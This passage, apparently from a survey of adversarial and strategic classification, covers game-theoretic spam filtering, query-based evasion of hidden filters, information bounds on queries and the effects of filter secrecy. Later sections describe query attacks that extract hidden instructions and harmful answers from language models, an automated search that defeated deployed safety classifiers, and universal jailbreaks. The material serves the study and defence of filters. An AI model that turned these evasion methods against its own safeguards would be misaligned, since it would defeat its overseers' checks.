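The hardest quantity for the defender to estimate is $r_a$, because it describes what the attacker believes about the filter. A thoughtful attacker would form this belief by considering how the defender builds the filter. But the defender builds it from a forecast of the attack, so the attacker has to estimate that forecast, the defender has to estimate the attacker's estimate, and so on. Assuming common knowledge avoids this regress, because in equilibrium the beliefs at every level are consistent with each other. Adversarial risk analysis doesn't make that assumption, so it has to cut the regress off at some level.

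Rios Insua and colleagues recommend continuing until the defender has no information for the next level, and giving that level a non-informative distribution, which favours no possibility over another. Naveiro and colleagues stop at the first level. They assume that the attacker's estimate is the probability the defender would give to the message being spam, plus or minus a small error.

The answer can depend on the level at which the method stops. In the two-phrasing game, each added level reverses which phrasing the defender should block. Allowing for uncertainty about the attackers' level can reduce this problem. A defender who thinks attackers are equally likely to stop at either of two successive levels would predict each phrasing half of the time and have no reason to prefer blocking one over the other. But the defender would still need a basis for those probabilities.

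Mistaken beliefs about a spam filter matter less when words are easy to add. A spammer who underestimates or overestimates the filter will often add a word anyway, because the effort is small compared with the value of getting a message through.

### Whether priors only move the problem

One objection to the method is that a defender who can't name the attacker's detection cost may be no better at naming a probability distribution for it. One reply is that using a single number is also a choice of distribution, with all the probability on one value. Rios Insua and colleagues cite Ekin and colleagues (2019), who found that solutions based on such point estimates can be unstable and that those from adversarial risk analysis tend to be more robust.

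Naveiro and colleagues tested this. In their main experiment, the attacker's true values were the averages of the defender's distributions, which favours the method. They therefore ran a second experiment in which the attacker's estimates of the filter differed from what the defender assumed. They compared their filter with a game-theoretic one that treats those estimates as known.

When the attacker's estimates were close to the assumed ones, the two filters performed about equally well if the new filter assumed little uncertainty. If it assumed too much, it did worse than the game-theoretic filter. When the attacker's estimates were further off, the game-theoretic filter performed worse, while the new one still performed well. The new filter's accuracy stayed above 89% for every combination tested. When the attacker's errors came from a different kind of distribution than the filter assumed,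 its accuracy stayed above 87%.

This shows that allowing for error helps when the errors scatter around the right value. Naveiro and colleagues did not vary the attacker's gains and costs in this test, and the errors in the estimates had no consistent direction. A prior may not protect a defender whose estimates are off in one direction. In the example with bulk buyers, the defender gave a 40% probability to a detection cost of 2 and still chose the filter designed for a cost of 4. If all attackers are bulk buyers, the defender's payoff is −3, the same as if the defender had never considered that possibility.

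In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (2020), Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues tested whether a detailed model of the attacker is worth the effort. The spam filter had to model how often each message occurs. They extended the method to classifiers that don't, and to more than two categories. Given an object that an attacker may have altered, their method draws possible originals at random, simulates the attack on each, and keeps the originals whose altered versions resemble the object received. It then classifies those originals and averages the results.

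The experiment used 76 features of Windows programs to sort them into trojans, adware, viruses and harmless software. An ordinary classifier was right 68% of the time on unaltered programs, but its accuracy fell to 52% when an attacker could change one feature of each malicious program. A simple defence that treated every program one change away as an equally likely original also scored 52%. The full method scored 66%, so the improvement came from modelling which changes an attacker would want to make, rather than merely allowing for changes. However, the defender's distributions were again centred on the attacker's true values, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain would remain if the defender guessed those values poorly.

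For images, simulating the attack on every possible original takes too long, so Gallego and colleagues move the simulation to the training stage. They train a neural network on attacks of random strength and length, and make the attacker uncertain about the network's parameters. On a standard set of handwritten digits, this made the network considerably more robust against two common attacks. The method resembles training a safety classifier against a simulated attacker, but it uses random variation instead of a second language model.

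### Attackers who choose imperfectly

All the models so far, including adversarial risk analysis as Naveiro and colleagues use it, assume that the attacker finds the best option given some goals and beliefs. Level-k reasoning does not assume that players think through every level. A level-0 player follows a simple habit, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on.

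In the three-message example, suppose a level-0 attacker sends message 3 because it has the highest reward. A level-1 defender then always flags only message 3. A level-2 attacker expects this and sends message 2, which now earns 2. A level-3 defender flags only message 2, so a level-4 attacker sends message 3 again.

If the attackers are a mixture of levels, the defender needs to know the proportions. Flagging message 3 is worthwhile if more than a quarter of attackers send it, and flagging message 2 is worthwhile if more than half do. With 70% of attackers at level 0 and 30% at level 2, the defender should always flag message 3 and never message 2. Rios Insua and colleagues suggest learning the proportions over time. The defender starts with a count for each type of opponent and adds 1 to the count of whichever type best explains each observed move. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian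 Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Gallego Alcalá, 2021) develops a level-k scheme of this sort for programs that learn through repeated decisions in the presence of an adversary. The scheme works only if the opponent doesn't move up a level faster than the counts change.

The logit rule describes a different kind of imperfection. The player considers every option but makes errors, and makes costly errors less often than cheap ones. The probability of choosing message $v$ is

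$$P(v) = \frac{e^{\lambda U(v)}}{\sum_{v'} e^{\lambda U(v')}},$$

where $U(v)$ is the player's expected payoff and $\lambda$ measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs. At $\lambda = 0$, the player chooses at random. As $\lambda$ grows, the choice approaches a best response.

Imperfect attackers exploit a defender's mistakes less fully. If the true detection cost is 2 and the defender has installed the filter for 4, the messages earn 1, 1.5 and 2, and the attacks are as follows:

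| $\lambda$ | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 19% | 31% | 51% |
| 5 | 1% | 8% | 92% |
| no errors | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If the defender has the cost right, all three messages earn the attacker 1, so logit attackers send each a third of the time, whatever their $\lambda$. In equilibrium, the shares are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the filter is no longer the best response when the shares are equal. Always flagging message 3 gains the defender $4 \times 1/3 \approx 1.33$ per attacker and loses 1 to false alarms. Flagging message 2 gains the same 1.33 but loses 2. The best response is therefore to always flag message 3 and never flag message 2, which raises the defender's payoff from −2 to about −1.67.

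This improvement lasts only as long as the attackers don't react. Once they learn about the new filter, the messages are worth 1, 2 and −1 to them. With $\lambda = 1$, 71% of attacks then use message 2, and the defender's payoff falls to about −2.6, well below its payoff with the original filter.

A stable solution, which economists call a quantal response equilibrium, has to account for the attacker's reaction. If the attacker follows the logit rule with $\lambda = 1$ and the defender makes no errors, the filter still flags message 3 half of the time but flags message 2 only 8% of the time instead of 25%. Error-prone attackers send message 2 often enough to justify flagging it only if it looks better to them than the other messages. The defender's payoff is again −2, and committing to a filter first would raise it only slightly, to about −1.97. So in this example, knowing that attackers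 make errors helps the defender very little if they also adapt, and acting on that knowledge as if they didn't adapt is harmful.

### How people respond to a known rule

Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that the usual model of a fully informed, perfectly rational sender makes predictions that don't match the evidence. Hardt and colleagues' response rule is an example. Under such a rule, people change just enough to reach the threshold or don't change at all, so they should pile up exactly at the threshold and leave an empty band just short of it.

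Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for this pattern in several datasets. Many US lenders used a cutoff of 620 for their best loans, but credit scores from 2003 show no jump there. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives owners a reason to post fake reviews near the rounding points, but the ratings show no significant jump there either. Scores in New York high school exams did jump at the pass mark until 2012, because teachers raised their own students' scores while grading. The jump disappeared when a reform largely removed the teachers' opportunity to do this, although students still had a strong incentive to reach the mark.

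The exam case suggests that the standard model fits when people know the rule and have full control over the score. The teachers met both conditions and behaved as the model predicts, whereas students know the rule but can't choose their score exactly. An attacker with a copy of the filter is closer to the teachers, and one who can only send messages to it is closer to the students. The other two cases are weaker evidence, because lenders look at more than credit scores and many restaurants may never have tried to cheat.

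A field experiment in Kenya by Björkegren and colleagues, which Jagadeesan and colleagues also discuss, measured responses more directly. Participants used a phone app that estimated their income from their behaviour, and they earned a reward if it classified them as high earners. When participants were shown the exact weights in the app's rule, they tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. When they had less information about the rule, they often didn't even move in the right direction. So people who know a rule don't necessarily best-respond to it.

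Assuming perfect rationality also makes a model a poor guide to retraining in practice, because its conclusion can change completely when even one person in a thousand ignores the filter. Suppose a lender accepts everyone above a threshold, and some applicants below it raise their scores just enough to get in. The only people left just below the threshold are those who never change anything. They haven't inflated their scores, so the lender gains by lowering the threshold to accept the good borrowers among them. Strategic applicants then gather at the new threshold, and the lender raises it again. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove, for a filter with a single score, that a stable threshold exists if everyone is strategic, but that if any fraction of people is non-strategic, however small, no stable threshold exists and retraining swings back and forth forever.

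Their alternative, called noisy response, keeps the calculation but blurs the target. Each person responds perfectly to a slightly wrong version of the filter:

$$x' = \arg\max_u\,\big[\gamma f_{\theta+\eta}(u) - c(x,u)\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Here $\theta$ are the filter's true parameters, $\gamma$ is the value of a favourable verdict, and $\eta$ is a random error that differs from person to person, so some people fall short of the threshold and others overshoot it. Under noisy response, nobody makes a change that costs more than $\gamma$, whereas the logit rule gives every option some probability, including changes that cost more than $\gamma$. With noisy response, the gaps and pile-ups also disappear, and locally stable thresholds exist even if some people never react.

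The earlier example of a message that scores 5 shows how this affects the defender's choice. Suppose 100 attackers each gain 1.8 from passing and lose 1 for every point they lower the score. If they are fully informed, the defender should again choose a threshold of 3 and accept 40 false alarms, because a threshold of 4 would let all 100 attacks through and still cause 10 false alarms.

Now suppose the attackers' guesses are off by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 points, equally often. At a true threshold of 4, those who guess 2 or 3 give up because the change seems too large. Those who guess 5 or 6 change too little and get flagged. Only the 20 who guess correctly get through, so the defender loses 30 and should leave the threshold at 4.

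Jagadeesan and colleagues prove a general version of this result for filters with a single score. They consider every model in which people put in less effort than a favourable verdict is worth to them and never do worse when the threshold becomes more lenient. Under mild further conditions, the perfectly rational model leads to the strictest threshold. It therefore puts the greatest burden on honest people who have to meet it, which in content filtering consists mostly of false alarms.

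To use the noisy model, the defender needs an estimate of $\sigma$, the typical size of the errors. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose surveying a random sample of people about how they think the rule works. That may be feasible for loan applicants, but spammers are unlikely to answer, and those who did would have a reason to lie.

Researchers on security games have fitted the logit rule to the choices of people playing the attacker. In *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy Against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2011), Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues had volunteers choose which of several guarded targets to attack, and found that defences designed for error-prone attackers did better than the leading earlier method. The volunteers could see the reward, the penalty and the chance of a guard at each target, so their errors were in judging known odds. Someone trying to get past a content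 filter usually doesn't know the odds and also has to create the options, by writing messages that might work. A value of $\lambda$ fitted to the volunteers' choices is therefore weak evidence of how often such a person will find a message that passes.

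## Learning a hidden filter by querying it

Query models estimate how many queries an attacker needs to evade a filter while knowing little about it, and compare that number with how many the attacker can make. If evasion takes a million queries and the attacker can make only a thousand, the attack fails, whatever either side believes about the other.

Lowd and Meek set out this approach in 2005. Their attacker sees only the filter's verdicts, not its scores. The attacker looks for a message that passes and is as close as possible to the one they want to send, rather than trying to copy the whole filter.

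### Messages of near-minimal cost

The attacker has an ideal message $x^a$, such as the spam email with the best sales pitch, and knows one message that the filter flags and one that it passes. The attacker also knows which features the filter looks at and what it costs to change each of them. If changing feature $i$ by one unit costs $a_i$, message $x$ costs

$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,\lvert x_i - x_i^a\rvert.$$

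The lowest value of $a(x)$ among all passing messages is the minimal adversarial cost.

Lowd and Meek call a family of filters ACRE learnable (for "adversarial classifier reverse engineering") if a single method finds a passing message of minimal cost for every filter in the family and every cost function under study, using polynomially many queries. This means the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the space needed to write down the filter and the two starting messages. A family is ACRE $k$-learnable if the method finds a passing message that costs at most $k$ times the minimum.

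Linear filters, such as naive Bayes, add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. For continuous features, which can take any value, Lowd and Meek prove that linear filters are $(1+\varepsilon)$-learnable for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, so the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as they like. The proof relies on the fact that the attacker can always reach the minimum by changing a single feature. Suppose the ideal message scores 6 points above the threshold. One feature lowers the score by 3 points per unit at a cost of 1, and another lowers it by 4 points per unit at a cost of 2. Removing the 6 points takes two units of the first feature, at a total cost of 2, or one and a half units of the second, at a total cost of 3. Any mixture has a total cost above 2. An attacker who doesn't know the weights can find the better feature by searching along one feature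 at a time for the point where the verdict changes.

Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word occurs, are harder because the attacker can't adjust them by small amounts. Deciding whether a given feature can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method for it. But the attacker doesn't need to know this about every feature. If all changes count equally, Lowd and Meek prove that linear filters are 2-learnable, meaning an attacker can use polynomially many queries to find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

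The factor of 2 comes from comparing pairs of changes with single ones. Suppose the attacker has a passing message with ten changes, all of them necessary, and a version with four different changes would also pass. The strongest of the four must provide at least a quarter of the reduction required to get the score below the threshold. Because all ten changes are necessary, together they lower the score by only slightly more than the required reduction, and the weakest two provide less than a quarter of it. Replacing those two with the strongest of the four therefore leaves a message that still passes, with nine changes. A search that tries all such swaps can always find an improvement while a version with fewer than half as many changes exists.

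### The spam experiment

Lowd and Meek tried the second method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. One filter was naive Bayes and the other was a maximum entropy model, a form of logistic regression. Both flagged 10% of the legitimate mail in the test set, a high rate partly caused by inconsistent labels. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but for the most part the simulated attacker could change only words from a list. Lowd and Meek used three lists and ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of list and filter.

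| Word list | Filter | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 random words | naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
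| 1,000 random words | maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The messages found typically had a cost 10% to 17% above the minimum, and never more than 50% above it, which is within the guaranteed factor of 2. Against naive Bayes, using the full dictionary instead of the list of common words saved the attacker about ten words but took ten times as many queries.

These numbers leave out the runs that failed at the start because the attacker never found a single word that changed the verdict. This happened in 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% of runs against the maximum entropy model. Lowd and Meek expect that a real spammer could usually get around this by starting from a different pair of messages. They designed the method to be easy to analyse rather than to save queries, so an attacker who knew more about spam could use far fewer queries. The experiment is now mainly of historical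 interest because it used simple word-counting filters from 2005.

### Filters with a convex region

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. With a linear filter, both the flagged messages and the passing ones form convex regions. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to filters where only one of the two regions has to be convex. An example is a detector that passes everything within a certain distance of normal traffic and flags the rest.

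Nelson and colleagues show that when the flagged region is convex, an attacker can estimate how much a message must change to evade the filter without reconstructing the region's boundary, which can take exponentially many queries. Suppose a message has two continuous features, and the attacker measures a change by adding up how far each feature moves from its value in the ideal message. To test whether a total change of 4 or less can evade the filter, the attacker queries the four messages in which one feature has moved up or down by 4. These are the corners of a diamond that contains every message within the limit. If the filter flags all four, convexity means that it flags the whole diamond, so evasion takes a total change of more than 4, and the attacker repeats the test with a larger limit. If any corner passes, evasion takes a total change of at most 4, and the attacker tries a smaller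 limit.

With 100 features, the diamond has 200 corners. An attacker who knows that the smallest change needed to evade the filter is between 1 and 1,024 can find a message within 1% of that minimum in ten rounds, using at most 2,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee this result with fewer than 100 queries.

If the passing region is the convex one, testing the corners of the diamond isn't enough, because the region can cut through a side and miss every corner. Nelson and colleagues instead use a randomised method whose query count grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of features. For 100 features, that is ten billion queries, before constants and logarithmic factors. The method is efficient by the theory's definition but would be useless to most attackers.

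The way the attacker measures cost matters as much as the filter. In the diamond example, the cost is the sum of the changes to each feature. If it is instead the straight-line distance between the two messages, and the flagged region is convex, finding a message within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the minimum takes at least

$$\left(\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^2}{(1+\varepsilon)^2-1}\right)^{(D-2)/2}$$

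queries in the worst case, where $D$ is the number of features. For 100 features, the requirements are:

| Acceptable cost | Queries in the worst case |
|---|---|
| within 10% of the minimum | at least $2 \times 10^{37}$ |
| twice the minimum | at least 1.3 million |
| about ten times the minimum | at most 2,000 |

The last row uses the corner test again, with the same starting range. So the filter is practically impossible to evade with the smallest possible change, but easy to evade for an attacker who can tolerate a much larger one. The first row should reassure a defender only if a larger change would ruin the message.

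### Filters that resist queries

For richer filters, no general method can work efficiently. Lowd and Meek give the example of a filter with yes-or-no features that passes exactly two messages. The attacker already knows one of them, but only the other is worth sending. Although the filter's rule is short enough to write on one line, each flagged query rules out only a single message. With 50 features, there are about $10^{15}$ possible messages, and the attacker has to try half of them on average.

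No mail provider could use such a filter, because it would also flag nearly all harmless mail. A usable filter must keep false alarms low, so it has to let through a wide range of messages, which limits how well it can hide the ones an attacker wants. The example therefore shows that no method works against every filter, but it doesn't show that any deployed filter is hard to evade.

*Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) proves a lower bound on the number of queries needed to attack a trained classifier. The attacker doesn't know which examples the classifier learned from or what random choices the training involved, so the classifier's errors could lie in many different places. The bound rises with the entropy of these error regions, a measure of how unpredictable they are. Two classifiers with the same error rate can therefore differ greatly in how many queries an attack takes.

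### How much one verdict reveals

In the simplest case, a filter flags a message if the share of suspicious words in it is above a hidden threshold between 0 and 1. The attacker first tests a message with a share of 0.5. If the filter flags it, the threshold is below 0.5, and the next test is at 0.25. If that message passes, the threshold is between 0.25 and 0.5, and the next test is at 0.375. Each query halves the remaining interval, so its width is $1/2^n$ after $n$ queries, or 1/1024 after ten.

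Information theory measures this in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and picking one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities takes ten bits. A verdict can't carry more than one bit, and it carries less if the attacker could have guessed it. If a query passes with probability $p$, its verdict carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

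bits. When one query in a thousand passes, the result is $0.0100 + 0.0014$, or about 0.011 bits. The last column of the table shows how many queries it takes to collect ten bits at each rate.

| Share of queries that pass | Bits per query | Queries for ten bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 | 124 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | about 880 |

A strict filter thus reveals little per query on average, as long as the attacker's queries rarely pass. When the attacker is 99.9% confident of a flag, a flag provides 0.0014 bits of information, while a pass provides almost ten.

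The rate depends on the attacker's queries as well as on the filter. A threshold of 0.001 is very strict, but the attacker in the first example would still find it in ten queries. An attacker who needs only one message to get through may not have to learn anything. If each attempt independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a thousand attempts will succeed.

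### A lower bound for language models

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, apply this accounting to attacks on language models. They write $T$ for what the attacker wants to find out and $Z$ for everything the attacker sees in a reply. The mutual information $I(Z;T)$ is the average number of bits by which seeing $Z$ reduces the attacker's uncertainty about $T$. If the attacker accepts a failure probability of $\varepsilon$, their main theorem puts the number of queries at

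$$N \geq \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I_{\max}},$$

where $I_{\max}$ is the most that any single query can reveal.

As stated, the theorem can't be right for a yes-or-no target. If both answers are equally likely and the reply gives the true one without error, it reveals one bit and a single query settles the matter. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the formula would require seven. Their version for a target with $K$ equally likely values doesn't have this problem, because it follows from a standard result called Fano's inequality:

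$$N \geq \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I_{\max}}.$$

With 1,024 possible thresholds and a 1% chance of failure, the lower bound is nine queries if each reveals at most one bit, so the ten-query search is close to the best possible. If no query could reveal more than 0.011 bits, the bound would be about 780 queries.

The bound assumes that the target doesn't change and that any randomness in a reply is drawn fresh each time, independently of the target. It holds even if the attacker chooses each query based on earlier replies. To apply it to a filter, a defender would have to know the most revealing query that anyone could send. Using the average over past queries instead would make the filter look safer than it is.

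Kaneko and Baldwin tested the relationship on seven language models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and several open models from the OLMo 2 and Llama 4 families. Each attack could use up to 2,000 queries to try to extract hidden instructions, obtain harmful answers, or recover text that the model had been made to forget. The attacker always saw the model's answer, and in some tests also saw its written reasoning, the probabilities it gave to each piece of text, or both. Kaneko and Baldwin used another neural network to estimate how much information these replies contained.

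Attacks needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answers, about a hundred when they also saw the probabilities, and a few dozen when they saw the full reasoning. For attacks that adapted to earlier replies, the number of queries was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated information, so twice as much information meant about half as many queries. Exact inverse proportionality would give a slope of −1 on a log-log plot, and the measured slopes for the seven models were between −0.97 and −1.03. One slope differed significantly from −1 at the 5% level, which is unsurprising with three tests per model. Attacks that rephrased the same request without using the replies showed no such pattern, with slopes from −0.32 to 0.26.

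The experiments support the claim that extra information speeds up an adaptive attack, but their setup only loosely matches the theorem's. The theorem concerns an attacker who wants to identify a hidden fact, whereas $T$ in the tests recorded whether an attack had succeeded. Knowing that a request failed is different from finding one that works. The tests also measured the information in the language models' replies, which is much more than a separate safety classifier's verdict provides. The figure of a thousand queries therefore doesn't apply to an attacker who sees only whether a message was flagged.

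The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in 2026 that an automated search had defeated two deployed safety classifiers. The search used accounts that were exempt from bans, and its only feedback was whether each input was flagged or passed.

### How well query models fit

Query models need no common knowledge. The attacker doesn't have to know the defender's payoffs, expect the defender to be rational, or guess what the defender believes about attackers. The attacker can test whether a message would be flagged, whereas in adversarial risk analysis the attacker's belief about this was the hardest quantity to estimate.

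Query-based models replace the assumption of common knowledge with other assumptions. In Nelson and colleagues' model, the attacker knows the filter's features, can query any combination of them, and always gets a clear verdict. They note that a real attacker would have to write an actual email with those features, which is often difficult, and might get noisy or incomplete answers. The attacker also has to know how much each change reduces the message's value to them. With a safety classifier, the verdict shows whether a request passed but not whether the answer is still useful, so the attacker has to check that separately.

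The models count all queries equally, although a flagged query can hurt the attacker far more than one that passes. In the threshold example, the ten-query search produces five flags on average. An attacker could instead start at 0 and move up in steps of 1/1024 until the first flag. This takes about 512 queries on average but never causes more than one flag, so it is the better method if avoiding a flag is worth more than about 125 extra queries. The attack with the fewest queries may therefore be a poor choice against a provider who bans accounts after a few flags.

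Query models can also show when it is reasonable to assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the filter. In the earlier example, a message is worth 2.5 to the attacker and evading a threshold of 3 costs 2, which leaves a gain of 0.5. If finding the threshold takes 40 queries at a cost of 1 each, the attacker recovers the cost of the search only after 80 messages. A model with a fully informed attacker is therefore a good approximation for a spammer who sends a million messages, since the search adds almost nothing to the cost of each, but a poor one for someone who wants to get a single message through. A universal jailbreak, a reusable attack that works on most forbidden requests in a domain, spreads the cost of the search over many uses, as bulk spam does.

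All of this depends on the filter staying the same. Nelson and colleagues assume that it doesn't adapt during the search, and the lower bound in *Bits Leaked per Query* requires a fixed target. At one query per second, the median attack on naive Bayes with the full dictionary would have taken three days, so a provider who retrained the filter every night would have changed it three times before the attacker finished. But the median attack on the maximum entropy filter with 1,000 random words would have taken two and a half hours. Retraining also doesn't necessarily make the attacker start again, because the new filter may flag mostly the same messages as the old one. Lowd and Meek left open how much of the attacker's knowledge would survive.

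The defender has no move in query models, which describe how an attacker learns about a filter that has already been chosen. The earlier games let the defender choose the filter but assume that the attacker already understands it. In a model that combined the two, the defender would choose a filter based on its false alarms, the effort needed to carry out an evasion and the number of queries needed to find one. The number of queries is hard to calculate for a neural network, because the theorems for linear and convex filters don't cover it and a failed search shows only that one method didn't find an evasion.

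## Whether secrecy protects a filter

An attacker can learn a hidden filter by querying it, but this takes time and the attacker may lose accounts. Security experts have long argued about how much that delay helps. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century cryptographer, held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, which is easy to replace if stolen. A trained filter usually has no separate key, so anyone who has its weights can predict its decisions. The closest thing to a key is the hidden random draw in the equilibrium filters described earlier, which works even if the attacker knows the probabilities.

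Hardt and colleagues called secrecy "not a robust solution to the problem", because information leaks and outsiders can learn a filter from its decisions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) later described the opposite view, held by some operators, that people can't game a rule they don't know.

### When people have to guess the rule

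Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) asked in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* what happens when an organisation designs a filter assuming that everyone will know it, but then keeps it secret. Their main example is a bank that screens loan applicants. Applicants see a sample of earlier applications and decisions, perhaps those of their friends, and use it to estimate the true filter $f$. They then apply Hardt and colleagues' response rule to their estimate $\hat f$ instead of $f$.

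Let $h(x)$ be the correct verdict on someone who starts with features $x$, and let $\Delta_g(x)$ be what that person submits if they believe the filter is $g$. The filter's error rate is then

$$\text{err}(f,g) = \Pr\big[f(\Delta_g(x)) \neq h(x)\big],$$

and the price of opacity is

$$\text{err}(f,\hat f) - \text{err}(f,f).$$

If the price is positive, the organisation would make fewer errors by publishing the filter.

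The price depends on two sets of people. The disagreement set contains everyone whose original features get different verdicts from $f$ and $\hat f$. The enlargement set contains everyone whose final result changes because they responded to $\hat f$ instead of $f$:

$$S = \{x : f(x) \neq \hat f(x)\}, \qquad E = \{x : f(\Delta_f(x)) \neq f(\Delta_{\hat f}(x))\}.$$

The enlargement set can be much larger than the disagreement set because people who adapt change only as much as they think necessary. They therefore all end up close to the boundary, where a small mistake can change how they are classified.

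The earlier school example shows how large the difference can be. The school wants families that already had more than 50 books, and a place is worth 20 books to each family. The school therefore requires 70. Suppose 1,000 families apply, ten with each number of books from 1 to 100. If the families know the requirement, the school makes no errors. The table shows what happens if they are wrong about it.

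| Believed requirement | Families in the disagreement set | Qualified families rejected | Price of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 69 | 10 | 190 | 19 points |
| 71 | 10 | 10 | 1 point |
| 80 | 100 | 100 | 10 points |

If families believe that 69 books are enough, those with 51 to 68 buy enough to reach 69, those with 69 buy nothing, and all of them miss by one book. If families believe they need 71, only those with 51 give up, and the rest buy more than they need and get in. An estimate one book too low therefore does more damage than one ten books too high.

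Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone in the enlargement set would pass if the filter were public and fails when it is secret. Some of these people are unqualified, and rejecting them corrects an error that the public filter would have made. But the public filter can't have made more such errors than $\text{err}(f,f)$, so the price of opacity is at least

$$\Pr[x \in E] - 2\,\text{err}(f,f).$$

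If a public filter misclassifies 3% of people and the enlargement set contains 10% of them, secrecy adds at least 4 percentage points to the error rate.

They also claim that the price can come arbitrarily close to 1 when people's scores follow a bell curve and the better half are qualified. But the price can't exceed 1/2 in this case, because secrecy only turns acceptances into rejections, and rejecting the unqualified half is correct.

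Their simulation of the bell-curve case comes close to that limit. When each person saw only a few earlier decisions, the price was about 0.5, meaning that secrecy caused nearly everyone who was qualified to be rejected. The price levelled off at about 0.3 once people saw around 100 decisions, even though their estimates of the threshold were by then almost exactly right. This is probably because even very good estimates are often slightly too low, and anyone who aims even slightly too low fails.

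### The loan experiment

Ghalme and colleagues also used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. They used Hardt and colleagues' method to train a filter to predict whether a request had one of the site's better credit grades, based on six features that applicants might change, such as available credit and the number of credit inquiries. They then simulated the applicants' responses. An ordinary classifier was right 84% of the time when nobody adapted, and this filter did about as well when applicants adapted with full knowledge of it.

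When the applicants had to estimate the filter from a few examples, its accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points, to the same level as if nobody had adapted. With 4,096 examples each, accuracy was still about 4 points lower, and many applicants moved in the right direction but stopped short of the boundary. Going slightly further than they thought necessary could close the gap, but this took about 1,000 examples and extra effort equal to 10% of the maximum effort they were willing to make.

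The site also had a social network, so Ghalme and colleagues could simulate applicants who learn only from friends and friends of friends. One applicant would have received a loan without changing anything. Most of the people she could observe had been denied, so she misjudged the rule, changed her application and got rejected.

These results depend on Ghalme and colleagues' bank keeping a filter that it built for fully informed applicants. That filter demands extra effort from people who don't know what effort to make. But if secrecy stopped all families from buying books, the school could require 51 and make no errors. Ghalme and colleagues prove that an organisation can learn a good filter if it knows how people will respond to the hidden one, but an organisation that hides its rule usually can't predict the response. They also found cases in which secrecy reduced errors.

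### Releasing part of the rule

An organisation can also reveal partial information about its filter. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models people who share a prior over the possible filters. The organisation announces a set of filters that must include the real one. People rule out any filter outside that set, then choose the change that maximises their probability of passing minus the cost of the change.

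One of their examples, with the numbers multiplied by ten, has two applicants taking a test. Without preparation, the weak one would score 0 and the strong one 4. Each applicant gains 10 by passing and loses 1 for each point added by preparing. The examiner wants to pass only people who would score at least 3 unprepared. The real pass mark is 5, but the applicants think there is a 20% chance it is 1, a 10% chance it is 5 and a 70% chance it is 7.

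| Announcement | Weak applicant aims for | Strong applicant aims for | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| the mark is 5 | 5, passes | 5, passes | 1 |
| nothing | 7, passes | 7, passes | 1 |
| the mark is 1 or 5 | 1, fails | 5, passes | 0 |

After the partial announcement, the applicants think the mark is 1 with probability 2/3. The weak applicant expects $6.7 - 1 = 5.7$ from aiming for 1 and $10 - 5 = 5$ from aiming for 5, so 1 looks better. The strong applicant is already above 1 and needs only one more point to be certain of passing. The announcement is true, but it works by making the wrong mark attractive to the weak applicant, whom the examiner wants to fail.

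To find such an announcement, the organisation has to know what people believe, which is as hard here as in the Bayesian games. Cohen and colleagues prove that even with that knowledge, finding the best announcement is NP-hard for general priors, although a fast method exists when all candidate filters are equally likely. The example also assumes that each applicant gets only one attempt. If the weak applicant could retake the test, failing with a score of 1 would reveal that the mark is 5.

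*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) assumes that people are extremely cautious instead of giving them a prior. They change something only if the result would pass every filter in the announced set. For example, an employer might say that an interview will test either problem solving or knowledge of algorithms. Candidates who are good at only one must then prepare for the other, and some will decide that this is too much work.

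In a simulation with two features, a filter designed for full disclosure was right 88.4% of the time. Announcing two possible filters raised this to 94.5%, and announcing three raised it to 99.2%. Accuracy usually peaked at a moderate amount of ambiguity. Ambiguity about the threshold alone can't produce such gains. It can discourage people from adapting, but it can't raise accuracy above what the best filter would achieve if nobody adapted.

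Hikri and Rosenfeld's assumption suits a job candidate better than an attacker. An attacker who can send a thousand messages doesn't need a guarantee that any particular one will get through, so an announcement that deters cautious people may have little effect.
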